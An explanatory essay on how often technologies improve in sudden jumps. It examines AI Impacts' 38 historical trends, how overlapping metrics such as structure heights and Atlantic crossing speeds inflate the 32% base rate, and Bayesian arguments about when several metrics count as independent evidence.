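# Overlapping technology trends and the base rate of discontinuities

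## What is a technological discontinuity, and how is its base rate estimated?

A technological discontinuity is an abrupt advance in some measure of a technology, far beyond what past progress would have suggested. Most technologies improve in small steps, so extending the recent trend often gives a good forecast, but occasionally the forecast is badly wrong. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives explosives as one example. Over roughly a thousand years, they went from about half as effective as the same weight of TNT to about twice as effective. Then, in 1945, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective.

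The base rate of discontinuities is how often they occur in a given class of cases. Forecasters use it as a starting point before considering the details of a particular case. Much of the evidence on this rate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Its researchers, including Katja Grace, collected 38 historical trends, on subjects from ship size to superconductors, and looked for jumps in each.

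### Metrics, trends and events

Which structure holds the world height record depends on whether one counts radio masts held up by cables, spires that have since collapsed, and antennas on roofs. Each set of choices defines a different *metric*, a quantity by which one can measure progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* uses four: the tallest structure ever built on land, the tallest freestanding structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time, and the tallest building ever. The history of the best value on one metric is a *trend*, and the four trends together make up one *area*, structure height.

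An *event* is a single invention, object or feat that causes a jump in one or more trends. One example is the Eiffel Tower, which was completed in 1889 and stood 300 metres tall. In the first two trends, which track the all-time record, it came about 10,000 years early, because in more than four thousand years nobody had built anything over twenty percent taller than the tallest pyramid. In the trend for structures still standing, it came only 54 years early, because damage to some of the old record-holders had lowered the record and builders had been raising it again quite quickly just before 1889. The trend for buildings shows no jump that year, since it only includes structures with floors and regular occupants.

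So the size of a discontinuity depends on both the event and the metric. The Eiffel Tower, for example, was a jump of at least three different sizes, according to which metric is used.

### How AI Impacts calculates the size of a jump

The calculation begins with choosing a metric, usually from many candidates. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight for the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, including the cotton that a worker can gin in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. The researchers chose largely based on what data were available. They also passed over metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as near-duplicates of other metrics. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed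 to detonate the bomb will probably jump too. They gave no rule for how similar two metrics could be, and they included all four height metrics.

The researchers next estimate the past rate of progress. At each new data point they decide the shape of the trend so far, nearly always treating it as linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year). They count a curve that does not bend upwards as linear, and lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. They then choose a stretch of the record and take the average rate between its first and last points, rather than fitting a line. If progress seems to have sped up, they generally wait for a second fast step before accepting the new pace as the trend.

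The last two steps convert the new point into years of progress at that rate and subtract the years that actually passed. For a linear trend:

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

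For an exponential trend, the same reasoning applies to the logarithms of the values. If the metric in the example had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also two units a year at a level of 600, the step to 800 would equal about 86 years of growth, and the discontinuity would shrink to about 81 years. The choice of trend can matter much more than this. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also fits a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

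Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, it counts only progress that came ahead of schedule. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the missed progress in a day, its discontinuity is zero.

The calculation does not work for some data points. A point with fewer than two earlier ones has no past rate to compare against, and the first step on a new metric, from zero to something, would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world on the first day of production, and excludes such cases as a separate phenomenon.

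### Thresholds and the "robust" judgement

AI Impacts records a jump as a discontinuity if it exceeds ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Jumps of less than 100 years are moderate and those of 100 years or more are large, so the worked example falls just short of large. A modest improvement can be a large discontinuity if the earlier trend was slow enough. The Washington Monument was only about 16% taller than the tallest pyramid, but it was a large discontinuity of 106 years in the all-time height record.

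The size of a discontinuity is a poor guide to how surprised anyone should have been. If a trend is noisy, short or sparse, new points will often land far from any line drawn through the old ones. Grace therefore judged whether each discontinuity was a clear break from a well-formed trend, and published her judgements case by case. AI Impacts calls the discontinuities that passed *robust*. The Pyramid of Djoser passed, but the Meidum Pyramid, some forty years later, did not. It was about 1,000 years ahead of the calculated trend, but after the first pyramid it was unclear what the trend had become. These judgements affect the final figures a good deal, because they exclude well over half of the large discontinuities.

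### Four things that "base rate" can mean

There are several ways to turn the identified jumps into a rate. These methods give very different numbers, and people do not always say which one they are using.

One can estimate the base rate as the *share of trends* with at least one jump. In the AI Impacts collection, 32% of trends had a large robust discontinuity, but AI Impacts treats this figure as an upper bound at best because its researchers went looking for jumps. The share estimates how likely a metric is to have such a jump somewhere in its recorded history. It depends on the length of that history, since a trend with two thousand years of data has had more opportunities for a jump than one with forty.

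The base rate can also be estimated as the share of technologies that have had a discontinuity. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read briefly about each, and judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of these would pass the stricter AI Impacts test, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. His rate is the relevant one for predicting whether a whole field will ever jump in some way that matters, on any metric. However, it depends on what counts as one technology. A reply from the AI Impacts side pointed out that a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so most broad categories might contain a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this by sorting his list into broad and narrow fields. He found big discontinuities in 24% of each group, though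 medium ones were more common in the broad fields (29% against 10%). With only 12 big discontinuities split between the two groups, I don't think this check is strong evidence either way.

The *number of jumps per year* suits questions with a time limit, such as whether a given metric will jump within the next decade. AI Impacts found 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, or about a 1% chance over ten years. That figure is an average of each trend's own yearly rate. Dividing discontinuities by all the years on record instead gives around 0.02% a year, but this depends heavily on how many millennia of poor early data one includes. Sempere also arrives at about 0.1% a year, by multiplying a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity by a 1% yearly chance if it does. His rate is per technology and the AI Impacts rate is per trend, so their agreement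 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The last measure is the *share of progress* that came in jumps. In the average trend, 14% of all progress arrived in large robust discontinuities. This is consistent with a rate of 0.1% a year because a jump takes very little time but can contain a lot of progress. If a metric gains one unit a year for a century and then 100 units in a day, it has had one jump in a hundred years, and half of its progress came on that day. Grace reads the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust discontinuity, so it is the figure to use when the milestone is known but the date is not.

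### Why forecasters of AI want the figure

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from a dispute over whether AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most kinds of task, through a large jump or steady progress. A large jump might give one group enough of a lead to dominate everyone else, and the world might have little warning. If progress is steady, forecasters can learn more from extending present trends, and people have more time to react.

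AI Impacts first asks how likely a large discontinuity would be for a technology about which one knew nothing in particular, and then whether there are good reasons to think AGI is different. Proposed reasons include that AI systems may speed up their own improvement, and that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm that somebody will discover all at once. Its researchers found such arguments unconvincing, so they based their forecast mostly on the base rate. At that stage they had verified about five discontinuities and described the rate as extremely low. By 2020, when the collection was larger, Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

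Sempere starts from his 10% estimate and raises it to about 30% for AI, though he admits the adjustment was not principled. Others use the historical record less formally. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces part of the AI researcher Paul Christiano's case for gradual change to the smooth histories of earlier technologies. In all these arguments, an error of a factor of two or three in the base rate would change the conclusion.

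### One invention, several jumps

A single invention can affect several metrics at once. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, they produced large robust discontinuities in both the speed of passenger travel and the speed at which an army could deliver a payload, so the collection counts one flight twice. Grace notes this problem and says the absolute number of events is more interesting than the absolute number of discontinuities, since one can define arbitrarily many similar trends. Counting events avoids counting the flight twice in the numerator of a rate, but if the denominator is the number of trends, the two Atlantic speed records still count as two separate chances for a discontinuity.

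Trends are separate chances for a discontinuity only if they are statistically independent, meaning that learning the result of one does not change the odds for the others. Separate tosses of a coin are independent, whereas a thousand photographs of one toss give no more evidence about whether the coin is fair than a single photograph does. The chance that independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances, so if three independent trends each had a 32% chance of a large robust discontinuity, all three would have one only about 3% of the time. Yet the Pyramid of Djoser produced a jump in three height trends together, which was unremarkable because at that date the three trends consisted of the same record-breaking structures.

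Correlation describes how strongly two quantities move together. It is zero for independent quantities (though a correlation of zero does not guarantee independence) and one when they rise and fall in exact proportion. Most pairs of metrics from one area probably lie between the two. For example, the trend for tallest buildings did not include the Eiffel Tower, and it had a discontinuity of 383 years from New York's Singer Building in 1908 that none of the other height trends shared. A century later, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai was a discontinuity of 90 years in the trend for buildings, and of 32 and 35 years in the two trends for freestanding structures.

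## How much do the trends in the main historical collection overlap?

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in its 38 trends, but only 63 events caused them. The other 25 are repeats, in which an event that had already produced a jump in one trend produced another in a related trend. Repeats make up between 25% and 29% of the jumps however strictly one defines a jump:

| Type of discontinuity | Discontinuities | Events | Trends with at least one |
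|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 63 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 10 | 12 |

The widely used figure of 32% comes from the bottom row, since 12 of the 38 trends had a large robust discontinuity. The 12 trends and 10 events do not match one to one. The Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 Atlantic flight together produced large robust discontinuities in seven trends, while the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 each produced one in the same trend, the speed of sending a short message.

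### The trends by area

AI Impacts sorts the trends into about 21 areas, with a case study for each. The case studies cover 38 metrics in total, as the table below shows. The table merges three of these areas, the speeds at which passengers, messages and military payloads crossed the Atlantic, because for centuries the same ships set all three records. That leaves 19 areas.

| Area | Metrics | Trends | Discontinuities | Events | Trends with a large robust discontinuity |
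|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship size | Tonnage and displacement of Royal Navy ships; tonnage and displacement of all ships | 4 | 21 | 14 | 2 |
| Structure height | Tallest structure ever; tallest freestanding structure ever; tallest freestanding structure still standing; tallest building ever | 4 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Syphilis | US deaths; US cases; effectiveness of treatment; full cost of treatment, including side effects | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
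| Atlantic crossing | Speed for passengers; for short messages; for military payloads | 3 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Telecommunications | Bandwidth times distance for all technologies; the same for optical fibre; total bandwidth across the Atlantic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy; centre-of-mass energy; Lorentz factor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | Number produced per century; real price | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
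| Cotton gins | Cotton ginned per worker per day; cost per value of cotton ginned | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow light | Group index; pulse delay | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Explosives | Energy per weight; cost-effectiveness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine areas with one trend each | Bridge span; altitude; superconductor temperature; light intensity; airspeed; land speed; chess programs; image recognition; firing rate of guns | 9 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
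| Total | | 38 | 88 | 63 | 12 |

Ship size, structure height and Atlantic crossing account for 11 of the 38 trends, but 62 of the 88 discontinuities and all 25 of the repeats. At least for discontinuities, the collection's overlap is therefore concentrated in these three areas.

Smooth trends overlap too, although this is harder to see because they have no discontinuities to match up. The ten trends for syphilis, telecommunications and particle accelerators are all smooth. Two of the accelerator metrics are particle energy and the Lorentz factor, which is a particle's energy divided by its energy at rest. For any one kind of particle, the two rise in exact proportion, so if progress in energy is smooth, progress in the Lorentz factor will usually be smooth as well. Overlap has therefore added to the number of trends without discontinuities as well as the number with them.

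Some of the 38 are barely trends. Grace puts seven in a category where data were usually so hard to find that the researchers mostly just asked whether one particular development could have been a jump. None of the seven had a discontinuity, but all count towards the 38.

The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. AI Impacts reports eight discontinuities in bridge span on its main page, but includes only five in the total of 88. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lists six discontinuities in the displacement of Royal Navy ships, but the total includes eight. These differences do not affect the ten large robust events. Grace expected more errors to turn up, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three such events.

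### Events that appear more than once

Eighteen of the 63 events produced a discontinuity in more than one trend. These are the most important of them:

| Event | Discontinuities, in years | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | About 8,500 in each of three height trends | Yes |
| Columbus's second voyage, 1493 | 1,465 in each of the three Atlantic trends | No |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | 416 in tonnage, 407 in displacement | Yes |
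| HMS *Warrior*, 1860 | 77 in tonnage, 59 in displacement | Yes |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | About 9,400 in each of two height trends, 54 in a third | Only the 54 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 351 for passengers, 351 for military payloads | Yes |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | 19 in each of three height trends, 10 in the fourth | No |
| Burj Khalifa, about 2009 | 32 and 35 in two height trends, 90 for buildings | Only the 90 |

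Columbus's second voyage shows how little it can take to produce large discontinuities in three trends. He crossed at 5.8 knots, against about 3.3 on his first voyage, and the earlier trend was little more than that first crossing and some guesses about drifting and Viking ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) suggests that the improvement had little to do with technology. Crossing times vary, the crew had gained experience, and this time Columbus was trying to reach the place where he landed. Grace did not count the jump as robust in any of the three trends, so it affects the count of large discontinuities but not the 32%.

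### Where the overlap comes from

Most of the repeats exist because two trends share some of their data. The record for all structures and the record for freestanding structures are identical until 1954, when cable-supported radio masts became the tallest structures on land. Each trend has six discontinuities, and AI Impacts notes that the first five are the same in both. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* reuses the passenger data up to 1957, because the fastest way to send a weapon across the ocean was also the fastest way to send a person until the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Five of its six discontinuities are also passenger discontinuities. Messages also travelled by ship until the first telegraph cable in 1858, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

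When trends share data, an error in that data affects all of them. The size of the Pyramid of Djoser discontinuity depends on an earlier rise in the height record, from 5 metres in about 10,000 BC to 13 metres in about 4000 BC. The 13-metre structure is the Anu Ziggurat, a Mesopotamian temple platform, and Grace came to doubt the figure because the temple on top looks about as tall as the platform. If the true height was 26 metres, the earlier trend would be steeper and the pyramid's lead over the previous record smaller, so the discontinuity would fall from about 8,500 years to about 1,800. It would still be large, as Grace says, but it would shrink in all three height trends.

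Trends also overlap when one metric contains another. Anything that can carry a passenger across the Atlantic could also carry a weapon, so the payload record is always at least as fast as the passenger record. The two records are the same while passenger vehicles are the fastest of all. Once something else is faster, a jump in the narrower metric may not change the wider one. Concorde's crossing at 1,035 knots in 1973 was a discontinuity of 19 years for passengers, but missiles had already made the trip at roughly 10,000 knots. Similarly, Taipei 101 was a discontinuity of 13 years for buildings in 2004, but at 509 metres it was well short of the freestanding record of 553 metres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) measures data rate times distance both for all technologies and for optical fibre alone, so its first metric contains its second.

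Two metrics can also measure different quantities and still jump together because of a common physical cause. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's ships is an old estimate of cargo capacity that shipbuilders calculated from length and width, while displacement is the ship's weight. Neither metric includes the other, but a much bigger ship will normally have higher values for both. HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two warships with an iron hull and armour plating, was a robust discontinuity in each. AI Impacts looked up displacement figures partly to check that the jump in tonnage was not an artefact of the formula, and they confirmed that the ship was unusually large. But a second measurement of the same ship provides little evidence about how often other technologies jump.

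#### The *Great Eastern* and its borrowed baseline

The *Great Eastern* illustrates a less obvious dependence between trends. AI Impacts had no long-run data on the sizes of ships in general, so it compared this civilian ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships. It justified this by noting that the RMS *Persia*, the largest ship in the world in 1855, three years earlier, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. Since the largest ship of any kind could never have been smaller than the largest warship, and the two were so close in 1855, the overall maximum could not have been rising much faster than the naval one.

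The sizes of the *Great Eastern*'s discontinuities depend on growth rates from the naval data. Record naval tonnage grew from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At 22,990 tons, the *Great Eastern* was six times larger, an increase that would have taken 419 years at that rate. It took three years, so the discontinuity was 416 years. For displacement, the naval record had grown by about 0.41% a year and the *Great Eastern* was 5.3 times heavier, which gives 407 years. The 38 trends include both of these calculations and the two naval series behind them, so the area's four trends are two measurements of one navy's ships and two of one extra ship.

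#### Shared choices about curves and robustness

Even where the data differ, the same researchers decided how to extend the trends, and one decision about the shape of a curve affects four trends together. Both naval series fit a hyperbola quite well, and if AI Impacts had used that curve, all 19 of their discontinuities would have disappeared. The *Great Eastern* would no longer be a large discontinuity either. The number of trends with a large robust discontinuity would drop from 12 to 10, and the share from 32% to 26%. This isn't a strong reason to prefer the hyperbola because, as AI Impacts points out, the curve for tonnage reaches infinity in about 1869, so no ship in the years just before that, however large, could have been far ahead of it.

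Grace's judgements about robustness have the same effect. The Pyramid of Djoser is the only large robust discontinuity in each of the three height trends where it appears. If she had decided that the data before it were too old and sparse to form a clear trend, which would not have been unreasonable, the count would have fallen by three trends and the share to 24%.

### Links between areas

If the Atlantic trends are counted as one area, no event in the collection produced discontinuities in two different areas. Some areas do share a technology, though. The German V-2, which produced a 120-year discontinuity in the altitude record in 1942, and the Soviet R-7 missile, which produced one of around 500 years in payload speed in 1957, were both rockets. Aircraft likewise feature in both the general airspeed record and the Atlantic crossing.

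The R-7 also shows why trends linked in this way need not jump at the same time. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only travel far if it starts out very fast. Grace roughly calculates that a missile able to cross the Atlantic would have had to travel at about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the aeroplane trend. So steady improvement in rockets led to a jump in the Atlantic record once they could fly far enough to cross it. The altitude record required no minimum range, and rockets entered it fifteen years earlier.

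Two of the ten large robust events are connected through the *Great Eastern*, which failed as a passenger ship and then laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable in 1866. Grace thought it implausible that one jump caused the other, partly because other ships had laid the first cable. She thought they might share a common background, if the middle of the nineteenth century was an unusually good time for determined individuals to carry out huge and financially risky projects. This is speculation, and such links are probably much weaker than those between two records of the same pyramid's height, but they mean that even the areas are not perfectly independent.

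### When metrics of one technology give different answers

In several cases, though, a second metric gave quite different information. The clearest case is nuclear weapons, which were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts did not find that they were clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The evidence on cost is weak, but energy per weight could easily have improved much more than value for money, since the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A forecaster who knew only about the jump in energy per weight would have been wrong to assume a similar jump in value for money.

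The Eiffel Tower is different because its height was 300 metres on every metric that included it, but the metrics differ in the earlier rate of progress. For the two all-time records, AI Impacts used the average pace since about 10,000 BC, which was 1.4 centimetres a year. The tower added 131 metres to the record, which would have taken more than nine thousand years at that pace. For the record among structures still standing, AI Impacts used the pace since 1874, when the new spire of St Nikolai church in Hamburg took the record. That pace was 2.2 metres a year, so 131 metres would have taken about 59 years. Subtracting the five years since the previous record gives the 54 in the table.

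Grace counted the 54-year jump as robust, but not the jumps of more than 9,000 years, because there had been too little progress before them to form a clear trend. The Eiffel Tower therefore has a large jump on two metrics and a robust jump on another, but no jump that is both, so it is not on the list of large robust events.

Whether the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, counts as a discontinuity also depends on the metric, in this case on how long a message it uses. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, this was a discontinuity of about 2,000 years. But Grace estimates that messages longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable would have been no progress on a metric of the speed of sending long reports.

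### Counting events or counting trends

The telegraph also shows why the number of discontinuities means little by itself. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, but it could equally have chosen 150 or 160 characters, and the first cable would have been a huge jump each time. Grace therefore prefers to count events. She adds in a footnote that the number of discontinuities means more as a fraction of the trends considered.

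The advice about events works well for the numerator, since ten more metrics for slightly longer messages would leave the number of large robust events at ten. Using a fraction of trends protects less, because the fraction also depends on which metrics have near-copies. With those ten extra message metrics, 22 of 48 trends (46%) would have a large robust discontinuity. With ten extra syphilis metrics, presumably as smooth as the existing four, the share would be 12 of 48 (25%), even though the history of technology would be the same in both cases. Methods for correcting the rate therefore have to account for near-copies in the denominator as well as repeated events.

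AI Impacts had a rule against near-duplicates of metrics already known to jump, on the grounds that they weren't worth investigating separately. The rule could have limited the duplication. But it didn't discourage near-duplicates of smooth metrics, so following it strictly would have lowered the share of trends with discontinuities. In practice, the researchers applied it loosely enough to keep three height trends that are identical for thousands of years.

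This looseness is understandable, because AI Impacts wanted to learn roughly how easy it is to find large discontinuities and in what circumstances they arise. It did not set out to measure their frequency in a well-defined class of metrics. Its researchers often collected several related trends when the data happened to be available, so the number of trends in an area depends partly on what records people kept. The Royal Navy, for example, has two trends in the collection because one table on Wikipedia gave both the tonnage and the displacement of its ships.

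## When do two metrics of one technology count as separate evidence?

Whether two metrics of one technology count as separate evidence depends on the hypothesis being tested. The displacement of HMS *Warrior* helped check whether that ship was really a leap in size, but it helped little in estimating how often technologies jump. In general, a second metric can make it nearly certain that one technology jumped while hardly changing the estimate of how many technologies do.

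### Conditional independence and screening off

Two events are conditionally independent, given some fact, if someone who already knows the fact can learn nothing more about one event from the other. In symbols, A and B are conditionally independent given C if

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

where P(A | C) is the probability of A if C is true.

Events can be closely correlated and still meet this condition. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) borrows a medical example from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which bacteria in the blood cause both internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system. A patient with one symptom is more likely to have the other, since the first is evidence of an infection. But once a doctor knows whether the bacteria are present, one symptom no longer helps predict the other.

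Philosophers say that the infection *screens off* one symptom from the other, meaning that the symptoms are independent among people who have the infection and among people who don't. The idea comes from Hans Reichenbach, who proposed that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens one off from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that not every common cause screens off its effects from each other.

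In the simplest case, two metrics of one technology are independent once we know whether that technology jumped. Knowing only the base rate, the share of technologies that jump, does not make them independent. Someone who knew the base rate exactly and then learned that explosives had jumped on one metric would become more confident that explosives had jumped on another, but would have no reason to change their estimate for bridges. Given the base rate, then, only metrics of different technologies are independent, or close to it.

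Jumps in explosives and bridges are independent only given the base rate, which nobody knows. A jump in explosives is therefore some reason to think that jumps are common, and so to expect one in bridges too. Similarly, if a coin may be biased, a run of heads makes another head more likely. The tosses are independent only for someone who knows the bias.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that jumps are either common, occurring in 40% of technologies, or rare, occurring in 10%. Suppose also that a metric shows a jump with probability 0.9 if the technology had one, and with probability 0.05 if it progressed smoothly.

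If jumps are common, the chance that a given metric shows one is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. If they are rare, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. Dividing the first by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 2.9, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a forecaster who began at even odds would now favour "common" by 2.9 to 1, a probability of 74%.

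For n metrics of the same technology, with errors that are independent of each other, the ratio is

(0.4 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.6 × 0.05ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.05ⁿ)

For metrics of different technologies, the separate ratios simply multiply.

| Evidence | Chance if jumps are common | Chance if jumps are rare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric jumps | 39% | 13.5% | 2.9 |
| Two metrics of the same technology jump | 32.6% | 8.3% | 3.9 |
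| Three metrics of the same technology jump | 29.2% | 7.3% | just under 4 |
| One metric jumps in each of two technologies | 15.2% | 1.8% | 8.3 |

A jump recorded in a second technology multiplies the odds of "common" against "rare" by another 2.9, but a jump on a second metric of the same technology multiplies them by only 1.35. The second metric mainly helps to rule out a false alarm. A jump on any one metric is 18 times as likely if the technology really jumped as if it did not (0.9 against 0.05), and jumps on two metrics are 324 times as likely. For a forecaster who began at even odds between "common" and "rare", the chance that this technology really jumped is 86% after one such metric and 99% after two.

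However many metrics of one technology agree, they can't favor common jumps over rare ones by more than 4 to 1. At most, they can make it certain that the technology jumped, which is four times as likely if jumps are common as if they are rare. A forecaster who mistook ten agreeing metrics for ten technologies would arrive at odds of about 40,000 to 1.

The evidence from smooth metrics of one technology is also limited. One such metric favours "rare" by 1.4 to 1, and adding more can never raise this above 1.5 to 1. If the four smooth syphilis trends in the AI Impacts collection were counted as separate evidence, they would favour "rare" by about 4 to 1.

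Disagreement between metrics has a larger effect. If one metric jumps and a second metric of the same technology is smooth, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.2, because the jump looks more like a false alarm. A smooth metric from a different technology would lower it only to 2.0. So the second metric is worth collecting even for someone who cares only about the base rate, provided that it could have stayed smooth when the first one jumped.

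### Why agreement usually strengthens a case

Stegenga and Menon set out the basic argument for wanting independent evidence, which they credit to the philosopher Elliott Sober. If a hypothesis screens off two pieces of evidence from each other, the likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of their separate ratios. When each ratio is above one, the product is larger than either, so the two pieces together support the hypothesis more than one alone. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, calls this arrangement Sober's conjunctive fork. In the worked example, it holds for the hypothesis that this technology jumped, where 18 × 18 = 324, but not for the hypothesis that jumps are common, where multiplying would give 8.3 instead of the correct 3.9.

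Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* develops a related account, drawing partly on C. S. Peirce. Schupbach (2018) explains in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that two results are *confirmationally independent* regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not one already has the other. Screening off guarantees this, and such results jointly support the hypothesis more than either does alone. Confirmational independence is always relative to a particular hypothesis. Two metrics of one technology can be confirmationally independent regarding a jump in that technology, since each multiplies the odds by 18 in either order. But they are not confirmationally independent regarding the base rate, because a metric that would contribute a factor of 2.9 alone contributes only 1.35 after the other.

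William Wimsatt was more concerned with how scientists tell real phenomena from artefacts. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he describes using several methods to "triangulate" on a single phenomenon, and he calls a result robust if it survives the change of method. (Grace uses the word in a different sense.) As Schupbach presents Wimsatt's argument, if each of n methods misleads with probability p, and they fail independently, all of them mislead with probability pⁿ. Three such metrics, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, would all show a false jump only once in 8,000 cases. This is a strong reason to measure one technology in several ways, but it only helps establish whether the jump was real.

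#### Shared errors

Wimsatt's calculation depends on the methods failing independently. Stegenga and Menon show what can happen when they don't, using the example of the mesosome, a new structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. They had seen it with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways, and later researchers purified it and tested its function. Partly because of new ways of preserving the bacteria, most scientists eventually concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. Wimsatt calls such false agreement *pseudorobustness*.

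The three height trends that rely on the doubtful height of the Anu Ziggurat have the same weakness. In the worked example, a second metric that shares every possible error with the first adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 2.9 and the chance that the jump was real stays at 86%.

Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods are ever completely separate, and think that shared assumptions are a problem only if there is a real chance that they are wrong. For example, the height trends also share the date of the Eiffel Tower, which is unlikely to be wrong.

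They also argue that two lines of evidence can use different materials or theories and still be probabilistically dependent. In some cases, two such pieces of evidence together support a hypothesis less than one does alone.

### When varied evidence fails to help

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the view that more varied evidence gives stronger support, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) read it as the claim that positive results from several independent instruments are better than positive results from one, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*. Their model produced exceptions to the thesis, and Claveau presents a simplified version of the model.

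In this version, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source reports in favour of the hypothesis with a fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one has a 20% chance of a positive report. One positive report then favours the hypothesis by 1.6 to 1. Two positive reports from sources whose reliability is independent favour it by 2.4 to 1. But if the sources are either both reliable or both unreliable, the figure is 3.8 to 1, so the less varied evidence is stronger.

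This happens because the model treats unreliable sources as randomisers. Two random reports from an unreliable instrument would often conflict, so agreement suggests that the instrument is reliable. Agreement between independent sources is weaker evidence that either one is reliable. In general, the independent pair is better only if the chance that a source is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable source gives a negative report, is below one half. In the example the product is 0.72.

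Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. If a researcher runs the same command on the same data twice, the computer will give the same correlation, so the second result is no evidence that the first was meaningful. Another of his examples is OPERA, an experiment that appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. Repeating it with an identical setup would have persuaded few physicists, because they suspected a systematic error. Another group, ICARUS, could provide better evidence because it used a different detector, although it shared OPERA's neutrino beam.

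Claveau then changes the model so that unreliable sources are consistently biased. In this version, a second report adds nothing if the two sources share their reliability. In the numerical example, the odds would stay at 1.6 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 for independent sources. He also allows for partial independence and finds that more independence usually strengthens the evidence. It sometimes weakens it, but only if each source has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable.

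Claveau's version fits historical metrics better because most of their errors are fixed, as in the ziggurat example. Bovens and Hartmann's point could still apply when two researchers separately read an illegible record, since careless readings would probably differ. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise conclude that what we can infer from agreement depends on how we model unreliability.

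### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach doubts that independence of any kind captures what scientists look for when they vary their methods. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown first saw it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant, and wondered whether the unusual shape of the grains caused it. He then tried pollen from other plants, and later inorganic materials. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so they were far from independent, but each new one eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. The pollen from other plants ruled out the shape of the grains, and the inorganic materials ruled out some vital force in living matter.

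On Schupbach's account, a new result is usefully different if the favoured hypothesis would explain it well and some surviving rival would lead us to expect its absence. Its overall similarity to earlier results doesn't matter. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits when the agreeing results come from theoretical models, but the cases here are mostly measurements.

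This largely explains why AI Impacts was right to look up the displacement of HMS *Warrior*. The jump in tonnage could have arisen because the formula exaggerated the size of a long iron ship, in which case the displacement should have looked ordinary. But the main alternative to the hypothesis that jumps are common is that they are rare and large warships happened to have one. Only data on other technologies can rule that out, however many more measurements of warships we collect.

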